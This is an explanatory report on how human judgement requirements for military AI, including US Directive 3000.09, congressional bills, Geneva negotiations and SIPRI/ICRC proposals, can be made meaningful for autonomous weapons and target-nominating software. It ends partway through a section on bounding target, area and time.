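# Making "human judgement" requirements for military AI meaningful in practice

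## The systems, the people and the law involved

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for targets, to propose those targets to people and, in some weapons, to attack without a person's prior approval. Several governments have promised that people will nonetheless exercise judgement over the use of force. A rule to that effect is called a human judgement requirement. The best known is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. All such rules raise the question of what makes a person's approval of a machine's proposal a judgement. An officer who studies the images, doubts them and asks for a second source before approving leaves the same log entry as one who clicks "approve" because the queue is long. If the hurried click satisfies the rule, the requirement is nominal, meaning that an armed force can meet it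 on paper without the person's involvement changing which attacks take place.

### Weapons that select and software that proposes

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator still does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy has done roughly this since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for something to strike. People choose the area, and the drone finds and destroys enemy radars there. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites as an example the later Harpy NG, which can stay in the air for nine hours. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an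 Overhaul* calls the original Harpy only "arguably" autonomous, and the evidence for newer weapons is thinner. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous; it can reportedly select and attack targets without a radio link.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can begin an engagement without permission, but a human operator can step in and stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that protects warships. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider that when too many missiles are coming in, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun targets and hits the threats by itself.

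A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than enemy tanks in general. Horowitz's example is a fire-and-forget missile. A pilot who believes that a certain radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which later turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz remarked that the radar might be on top of a school. The missile and the Harpy do much the same thing in the last minute of flight, but they fall into different categories because the pilot had a particular radar in mind.

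A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. It does not fire weapons itself. Each proposed target is a nomination, and the person who rules on it is the reviewer. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), those ten included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

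Decision-support software strains the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon remains semi-autonomous even when machines find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the target. If software nominates a building, a reviewer approves it and a crew fires an ordinary guided missile at it, the attack involves no autonomous weapon only because the reviewer gave approval. If the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software selects the target in practice, although the decision is formally the reviewer's.

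Most discussion of these systems uses the image of a loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A system with a person "in the loop" cannot attack until that person agrees, while one with a person "on the loop" attacks unless that person objects. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy.

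The labels depend on how a force uses a weapon as much as on how engineers built it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which Just Security counts as a person in the loop. Officials use the terms even more loosely. A Defense Department official claimed in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But an autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, needs no operator once someone has activated it. Perhaps the official meant only that a person decides to switch the weapon on, in which case the phrase would cover almost any weapon that doesn't launch itself.

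Outsiders cannot always tell from a weapon whether it acted autonomously. According to a 2021 UN report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have been used in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without the drone having a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

The American definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that curtailed human judgement over the use of force. No revised text has become public.

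### From finding a target to assessing the strike

A strike comes near the end of a longer sequence called the "kill chain", which US forces commonly divide into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing a possible target, for example in drone footage or an intercepted signal. Fixing means working out what and where it is. Tracking means following it as it moves, so that the weapon hits what the analysts identified. At the targeting step, staff check the proposed attack against the law and the force's own rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority to approve the attack does so or refuses. A crew then engages, or attacks, the target. Assessing means checking what the strike hit, whether it needs repeating and whether the target was what everyone had thought it was.

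Machines can take part at every step. Just Security points to the war in Iran, where AI already automates or advises on work done before anyone aims a weapon and after it has fired. People also work throughout the process. Developers decide what the software will count as a sign of a fighter, commanders decide which kinds of target to pursue and where, and analysts feed the system and read its output. The reviewer usually sits at the targeting step and receives what the earlier steps have produced, perhaps a location, a label and a few images. If somebody has wrongly attributed a civilian's phone to a fighter while fixing the target, the reviewer sees that attribution presented as fact.

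Time also passes between the steps. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. Someone exercised judgement about attacking that formation, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area.

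### Three duties that call for judgement

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, places duties on attackers, whatever tools they use. The main ones, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), are that attackers may directly target only fighters, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives; that incidental harm to civilians may not be excessive; and that attackers must take all feasible precautions. Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that 175 states had ratified by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, but the core of the three duties also binds both countries as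 customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states.

Distinction is hard to apply because objects and people can gain or lose protection from attack. Tanks are always military, but a building becomes a military objective only if its location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bakery can become a lawful target on the day a headquarters moves into its back rooms and stop being one on the day the headquarters leaves. Civilians also lose their protection, but only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. This rule only works if someone who can act on the doubt knows about it, and a reviewer won't learn of it from a label on a screen that doesn't show its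 uncertainty.

Proportionality applies even when the target has been correctly identified. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. If a family sleeps next door to an arms store, someone has to estimate how many of them the blast would kill, judge how much destroying the arms would help the campaign that week, and weigh one against the other.

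Precautions are the most practical of the three. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For decision-support systems the duty to verify matters most, because somebody still has to check that a target the system nominates is lawful.

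Lawyers disagree about whether the precautions required before an attack must involve human judgement. Jensen argues that the rules prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to make it, and that weapons with autonomous functions may one day do it as well as people or better. He adds that states' views differ too widely to support any claim of an existing prohibition. A 2019 ICRC paper, which Jensen quotes, takes the opposite view. It says the rules call for context-specific judgements by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that AI in both weapons and decision-support systems must leave combatants able to make those judgements. The treaty's wording slightly favours the ICRC's view, because in 1977 only a person could "plan or decide upon" an attack. Against this, Jensen cites another lawyer, Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that this human-centred picture is only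 a product of the law's history. The dispute matters most for weapons that attack on their own. Where an army has a person review the software's output before a strike, that person decides upon the attack and, on the plain words of the treaty, has to verify the target even if Jensen is right about autonomous weapons.

### A test for the approval

A person reviewing a target nominated by a machine is exercising judgement, rather than just signing off, if their involvement would stop the attack when the machine is wrong. Correct nominations can't show whether a reviewer meets this test, because careful and careless reviewers both approve them and the same strike follows.

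"Wrong" has a broad meaning here. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A nomination can therefore be wrong because the man in the picture is a farmer, or because he is a fighter standing in a crowded market.

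"Involvement" is also broad, and need not mean taking the final action that fires the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, and that it includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. But the person has to stop an attack because something is wrong with it, and let sound ones proceed. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone only where she has established that there are no civilian radars meets this test, because she has stopped some wrong attacks in advance. She would fail it if she signed the same order without looking at the map. A reviewer who rejected target nominations at random would also fail, even though this would stop some wrong attacks by luck.

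To do this, a reviewer needs knowledge, time, independence from the machine and authority to refuse. The reviewer must be able to see the basis for a nomination and recognise when it is weak. Checking a claim also takes longer than reading it, so the reviewer needs enough time. Independence requires evidence that the same software did not produce, and the habit of resisting automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite available contrary evidence. The reviewer also needs formal authority to refuse and the ability to use it in practice. Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has no source except the machine's output, and even a well-informed reviewer cannot stop a nomination if superiors override every refusal.

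To illustrate these conditions with an invented example, suppose a decision-support system nominates 400 targets a day, and 40 of them are wrong. Eight reviewers work ten hours each, and one of them must approve each attack before it goes ahead. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the 40 from the rest. The army could truthfully announce that a human being approves every target, whether its reviewers rejected all of the 40 or none. The share of the 40 that reviewers reject is their catch rate.

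## What the requirements oblige armed forces to do

An army whose reviewers approve all 40 wrong nominations in that example may still have met its human judgement requirement, depending on the wording. Some rules bind the people who build a system and others bind the people who use it. The best-known rule probably does not cover targeting software.

### Allowing judgement and exercising it

The central sentence of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is a requirement about weapon design. Under the current text, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2012 original contained almost the same sentence. When the department reissued the directive in 2023, an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the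 website of the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

Because the requirement is only to "allow" judgement, a weapon meets it if an operator could exercise judgement while using it, even if no operator ever does. Other clauses set more specific design requirements. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must get feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the period and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. "Relevant personnel" must be able to audit its data sources.

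These clauses impose some limits. A drone that flew into the next valley to look for more tanks, against its commander's intentions, would breach them. But an operator can have a clear display, a working off switch and an accurate report on the sensor's condition, and still not know why the machine mistook a delivery van for a rocket launcher. The relevant personnel who can audit the data may be engineers on another continent.

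The directive also regulates conduct, though less directly. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This is the closest it comes to ordering people to use their judgement. But the principle covers developing and deploying AI as well as using it, so the department could claim to have complied because its engineers took care. No clause requires anyone to exercise judgement about a particular attack.

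In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee chose a stronger verb for its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Unlike a design duty, which more or less ends when a weapon enters service, this duty would apply to every attack. Test reports can prove that the department met a design duty, but showing that it met this one would require evidence of what people did.

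Suppose both kinds of rule applied to the army with 400 nominations a day. The screen displays the evidence for each nomination, the reject button works, and all eight reviewers have passed the course. Then a general orders them to clear the queue by dusk, and they approve everything. The designers have met the "designed to allow" requirement. But the army could reasonably be accused of breaching the "ensure personnel exercise" requirement, because its own order stopped the reviewers from judging. It could not easily blame them, since the duty to ensure falls on the institution.

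Other parts of the Senate draft are weaker. Forces would have to design and employ systems in a way that "enables" commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace that idea to a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep people in authority over lethal force. Like "allow", "enables" requires only that forces make it possible for people to exercise this responsibility. Responsibility also differs from judgement, since a commander can be responsible for an attack that she never considered.

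The draft adds some substance by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Read literally, a munition that finds and attacks targets on its own without a radio link would fail these requirements, although the directive permits such weapons once senior officials have approved them. The senators probably did not mean to outlaw them, since Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

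Whether the bill would create a duty or restate an existing one depends on the lawyers' dispute about precautions in attack. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, sets out American diplomats' position that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement when attackers distinguish fighters from civilians, assess proportionality and take precautions. If the diplomats are right, US personnel must already exercise that judgement, regardless of what the directive leaves out. If Jensen is right that the law prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to make it, they must do so only where a rule like the Senate's applies.

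### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "judgment" or "appropriate levels". The Senate bill does not define them either, as NOTUS pointed out. Neither text specifies how much thought a person must give to an attack, which facts they must consider, or who decides afterwards whether they gave it enough thought.

The US government defends the gap as deliberate, arguing that no single threshold could suit every weapon, mission and battlefield, or even every function within one weapon. The Lieber Institute's article gives the example of a system defending against a heavy drone attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. This argument has some merit, because nobody aboard a ship could study each missile that a Phalanx fires at, and a navy required to do so would lose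 ships. American officials add that fixed standards would handicap their forces against adversaries who accept no such limits.

All this supports varying the amount of judgement, but it does not explain why every amount should stay unwritten. A doctor who has to give an appropriate dose can look it up. The Pentagon could similarly require an officer to check the area for airliners before switching on a ship's gun, or forbid anyone to approve a strike on a man in his house without a second source. The directive contains no such rules. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, think the flexible standard has operational advantages, but they too want minimum review protocols and tighter control for high-risk functions. They warn that without these additions the standard may become "more formal than substantive".

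Mako and Al-Thani also read more into the phrase than the directive does. They write that, in practice, commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand a system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The directive's definitions contradict the override requirement, since they treat weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. The ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour, but that helps only if someone notices the behaviour while the weapon can still be deactivated.

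Such confusion is common. On War on the Rocks, a defence website, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive described two misconceptions. Advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the building believed the directive banned autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects to the noun "judgment" as well as the adjective before it. Its 2016 paper *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that "control" is a stronger word than "judgment" and broad enough to include it. A reviewer whose superiors overrule her has exercised judgement without controlling the outcome. A person can also have control, in a mechanical sense, without exercising judgement, if they have a working override but never look at the evidence. A rule that aimed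 to change which attacks take place would need to require both judgement and control.

### Software outside the directive

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". A program that analyses drone footage and recommends buildings to bomb does not carry explosives or launch anything, so on the natural reading it falls under the last of these exclusions. The duty to design for human judgement therefore does not apply to it.

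The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which counts a weapon together with the related equipment, services and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could still argue that targeting software is part of the weapon system, because bombs in a modern campaign depend on it to find their targets. But the same program may serve aircraft, artillery and drones, or produce an intelligence report that leads to no strike, so it would be odd to call it part of each weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS proposes updating the definition to include it, which suggests that the present one does not.

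Suppose a recognition program inside a missile picks out tanks for an operator to choose from. The directive applies to the missile, so its designers must leave room for the operator's judgement. An engineer then moves the program to a computer at headquarters, where it picks out the same tanks and a reviewer approves them. The missile is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, and the crew that fires it must have room for judgement, although they may receive only a set of coordinates. But nobody has to design the headquarters program so that the reviewer can exercise judgement, even though the reviewer is best placed to notice a mistake.

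The law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, still binds the reviewer. The Pentagon also has ethical principles from 2020 and a 2021 memorandum with six tenets for responsible AI, which cover software of every kind. Their authority is modest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review, contrasted the memorandum with a department instruction, telling KJZZ, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Four of the ten officials in her survey said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

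Reviewers' daily work depends more on the doctrine for joint targeting, the official US procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report appears on NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems. The shift to monitoring would move reviewers from in the loop to on the loop, so a distracted reviewer would let an attack through instead of delaying it, as happens today.

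The chapter is a forecast, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it authorises anyone to hand over decisions now. The revision also adds guidance on reducing harm to civilians. When asked about the change, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical. A more troubling gap is that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Outsiders cannot check whether other chapters set a minimum for the review of a nomination, because the department has released no version since the 2018 one.

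One clause in the Senate bill would close much of this gap. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would cover decision-support systems, which help plan attacks, whether or not anyone calls them weapons. But "incorporation" is vague enough that an analyst who chose the training data a year earlier could claim to have incorporated some judgement, as could the officer who wrote the list of permitted target types.

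### Human control as a rival standard

By 2013, campaigners were calling for a different standard. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, wanted "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it before agreeing on what it meant, which is also the main complaint against it. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so any advantage the standard has must come from the content its supporters have given it.

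In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes began with a case that almost everyone would reject, in which a person presses a fire button because a computer indicates that it is time, without any clear awareness of what is going on. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. Roff and Moyes concluded that control requires technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the machine and the surroundings, people must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. An army with good software could still fail this standard if it told its reviewers too little about the area they were about to bomb.

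Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were more cautious in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They started from the weapons that soldiers already use, reasoning that a standard that ruled out accepted weapons would be no use for judging new ones. A soldier who fires a guided missile at a distant ship cannot see everything the missile will meet, yet hardly anyone says the soldier lacks meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also proposed that the weapon should be designed and tested, and its operators trained, well enough to make control effective.

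The part about design, testing and training is close to what the directive already requires. The rest goes further, because it concerns the state of mind of the person who attacks. A reviewer who approves a label with no supporting evidence has not made an informed decision, even if the screen works well. When Horowitz's office later rewrote the directive, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But he still sees a case for something firmer, and told NOTUS in June 2026 that a law enshrining the human's central place in decisions to use force was "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

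American officials object that a rigid rule of meaningful human control could force operators to control weapons manually at all times, slowing their response to fast-moving threats. That would be a serious defect, but neither Roff and Moyes nor Horowitz and Scharre ask for manual control. Both accounts would let a machine aim and time an attack, provided that a person understood what it was about to do and could answer for the choice. The objection is stronger against the phrase "meaningful human control" on its own, which a hostile negotiator or an anxious lawyer might read as requiring manual control.

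Britain's Ministry of Defence declared in 2022 that it opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle, from design to use in battle. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "judgement" because it covers everyone who works with a system, including a reviewer who just clicks through a queue. The strength of the British requirement therefore depends on how strictly the ministry interprets "meaningful".

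### The text in Geneva

States have argued over these phrases for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, where a group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans cannot delegate to machines the responsibility for obeying the law. Since then the experts have worked on a "rolling text", a draft amended from session to session. Its compromise formula is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding standard phrased either that way or in terms of meaningful human control.

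The United States rejected the compromise, even though the term "context-appropriate" should have answered its main objection. The term allows the standard to differ between weapons, as US diplomats have long asked. In March, the US delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This suggests that the United States objects more to the idea of control than to a lack of flexibility.

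"Good faith" would also be an unhelpful test because it concerns the person's sincerity. A reviewer who approves every nomination because she honestly believes the software is always right acts in good faith but catches none of its errors. A standard of control would at least raise the question of whether she could have stopped the attack.

The talks proceed by consensus, so any delegation can hold up the text, and two did so at the session that ended in early September. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Washington Post* report, describes about 15 hours of closed-door work between the American and Russian delegations, each with some ten lawyers. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, two of the qualities on Roff and Moyes's list. They also removed a clause on ethical considerations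 and another that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the negotiations and the documents.

For decision-support systems, the most important change is the loss of the checking clause. It covered only certain targets, but it required a person to perform a specific act by a specific moment, so an investigator could have established whether anyone complied. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" specifies nothing so definite. Attackers already have a legal duty to verify their targets, so Washington could argue that the deletion changes nothing. But lawyers dispute whether a person has to carry out the verification, and the clause would have settled that for the targets it covered.

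The draft then went to the convention's review conference in November, which gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal force open, so it could become a treaty or a declaration. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in 2024 for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg. The Geneva talks have so far placed no new obligation on any army.

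### The American rules in December 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive, which the Pentagon must then review every year. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still carried the January 2023 version. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) No update has become public, so outsiders can still only hold the department to the 2023 wording.

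NSPM-11 gives some idea of what a successor might contain. It orders the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI. The new directive must ensure that the systems they adopt respect the chain of command. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its closest requirement is that AI be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An air force could meet that definition by reviewing the damage from its strikes each day and adjusting the software afterwards, without anyone having to judge an attack before it happened.

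The new text may still keep the old promise. The memorandum criticises foreign competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", and it says that systems must operate in accordance with the law. Pentagon officials also still promise human judgement in public. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said when announcing a network of AI agents for targeting and battle management that it would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". But a directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote, and NSPM-11 now gives it an occasion to do so every year. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public.

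A statute would be harder to change, and Congress is considering two versions. The Senate committee's version would write the duty into law but would not define "appropriate". Liang describes the House bill as less detailed and more deferential to the Pentagon, which it would require to update its directive and take into account many of the issues in the Senate bill. The House bill would thus leave the Pentagon to decide what counts as appropriate judgement, a question its officials have left open since 2012.

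The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate has not debated its own bill. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 votes for and 46 against; it needed 60 to pass. In mid-November the staff of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise. In early December the Pentagon was still seeking legislation for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. No agreed text of the judgement clause had become public by then.

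If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The work would then start again under Democratic committee leaders, since the Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. His bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied most of that committee's language on autonomous weapons.

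## At which stage a person makes the judgement

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the bills in Congress state when a person must exercise judgement. Someone could do it years before an attack, by helping to specify the weapon, or in the last seconds, by watching a video feed and deciding whether to abort. People who judge late know more about the circumstances of the attack, but earlier decisions have already limited what they can change.

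### From design to supervision

In 2018 the expert group in Geneva divided a weapon's life into phases, from the first study of its requirements to the assessment of what it hit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, adopted these phases but objected to giving them equal weight. In a force that also uses decision-support software, a person can make the judgement at six main points: design, planning, nomination, approval, launch and supervision.

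At the design stage, engineers choose the sensors, define what the software will treat as a target, and decide whether to include a radio link for aborting an attack. Lawyers also review the weapon before it enters service. A commander in the field cannot add an abort link to a munition built without one. For Boulanin and colleagues, the most basic design requirement is therefore that users can restrict what the weapon attacks, where and for how long.

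Planners set the objectives, the types of target and the rules of engagement. They may also put schools and hospitals on a no-strike list. They can revise all of this until the attack, but they cannot go back and observe what nobody watched at the time. If surveillance drones spent the week over the northern half of a town, the staff planning a strike in the southern half will know little about who lives there.

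A reviewer at the nomination stage can still reject the target, but usually sees only the evidence the software selected. If the software discarded footage of children entering the building, the reviewer has no reason to ask for it.

The person approving an attack may have more or less choice over the target. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, whose classification the SIPRI and ICRC report uses, distinguish four arrangements: a person deliberates about a target before any use of force, chooses from a list the machine supplies, approves a target the machine has selected, or has only a veto over an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Choosing from a list and approving a selection count as human control only if the person deliberates about the specific target. Otherwise, Boulanin and colleagues warn, these arrangements could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". A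 commander can withdraw approval until launch, but a crew that has received only coordinates cannot tell whether anything has changed since the reviewer approved the target.

Launch is the last point at which a person can hold back every kind of weapon, because a munition without a radio link then follows its settings whatever it encounters. Boulanin and colleagues date the legal start of an attack from the moment someone activates an autonomous weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that matches its target profile. On this interpretation, the person who activates the weapon must judge everything it might hit until it switches off. On another interpretation, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which may happen when nobody is watching.

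At the supervision stage, a person with a live link can still stop the weapon if there is time. Assessing the damage after the strike can improve only the next attack.

### The case for judging in advance

Michael Horowitz defends advance judgement with examples of weapons that few people object to. The operator who switches on a Phalanx has already judged that anything flying fast towards the ship is a missile, and does not need to judge each one. The pilot who fires at a radar makes the whole judgement before launch. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that guided weapons are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War. In his view, the human requirement for both a bow and arrow and an autonomous weapon is that a trained commander chooses to use it in a context they believe is lawful, and answers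 for the result.

He applies the same reasoning to newer weapons. A loitering munition might carry an image classifier trained to recognise Russian tanks, and compare one image after another until it finds a match. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in a minute, so it strikes soon after the pilot's judgement, whereas the munition searching for tanks may act on a much older judgement.

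Another argument for early judgement is that nobody in a modern force attacks alone. Boulanin and colleagues draw on Merel Ekelhof, who describes control as distributed among the many people involved in targeting, including those who plan the mission. A pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud may not see the target, but an analyst may have watched the building for three days and a lawyer may have checked the estimate of civilian harm. On this account, other people have judged the attack even though the pilot has not.

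Ekelhof's account describes how armies work better than the image of one person in a loop does. But dividing the work strengthens control only if each person has a definite task. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed staffing robots with one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer, so a single robot with one weapon would need three people. In a targeting cell with less definite roles, an analyst may assume that the reviewer will check a label, while the reviewer assumes that the analyst already has, so neither checks it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that distributing roles can dilute control, and insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control when a force uses the weapon.

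### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

People who judge in advance can judge only the circumstances they expect. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force (ICRC, 2021). Sometimes these details make no difference. The Phalanx operator does not know which missile will arrive first, but any incoming missile is military and will remain so. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users may rely on the assumption that warships and incoming missiles will remain military targets. They do not accept this assumption for a bridge, which is a military objective only in some circumstances, unless someone also controls the surroundings in real time.

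The radar-seeking missile is a harder case than Horowitz suggests. The target will probably still be a military radar when the missile arrives a few minutes later, so the pilot's judgement about it should hold. But if the radar is on a school, the pilot also needs to know whether there are children inside, and can judge that before launch only if someone has found out about the school.

With landmines, years can pass between the judgement and the attack. Whoever lays a mine has to make the entire judgement in advance, and a mine that works exactly as designed can still kill a farmer who returns to his field after the soldiers have left. Armies tried to protect civilians with fences and warning signs, but these measures failed, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

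Experts at the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC report disagreed about whether better technology could one day take over such judgements, as Jensen and the ICRC do. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) described important parts of the question as still debated or underexplored. In the meantime, both sides at the workshop could agree on practical limits to how forces use these weapons.

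### Bounds on target, area, time and surroundings

SIPRI and the ICRC propose reducing how much a person has to foresee. A commander would restrict the type of target, where the weapon can attack, how long it stays active and the surroundings in which it operates.

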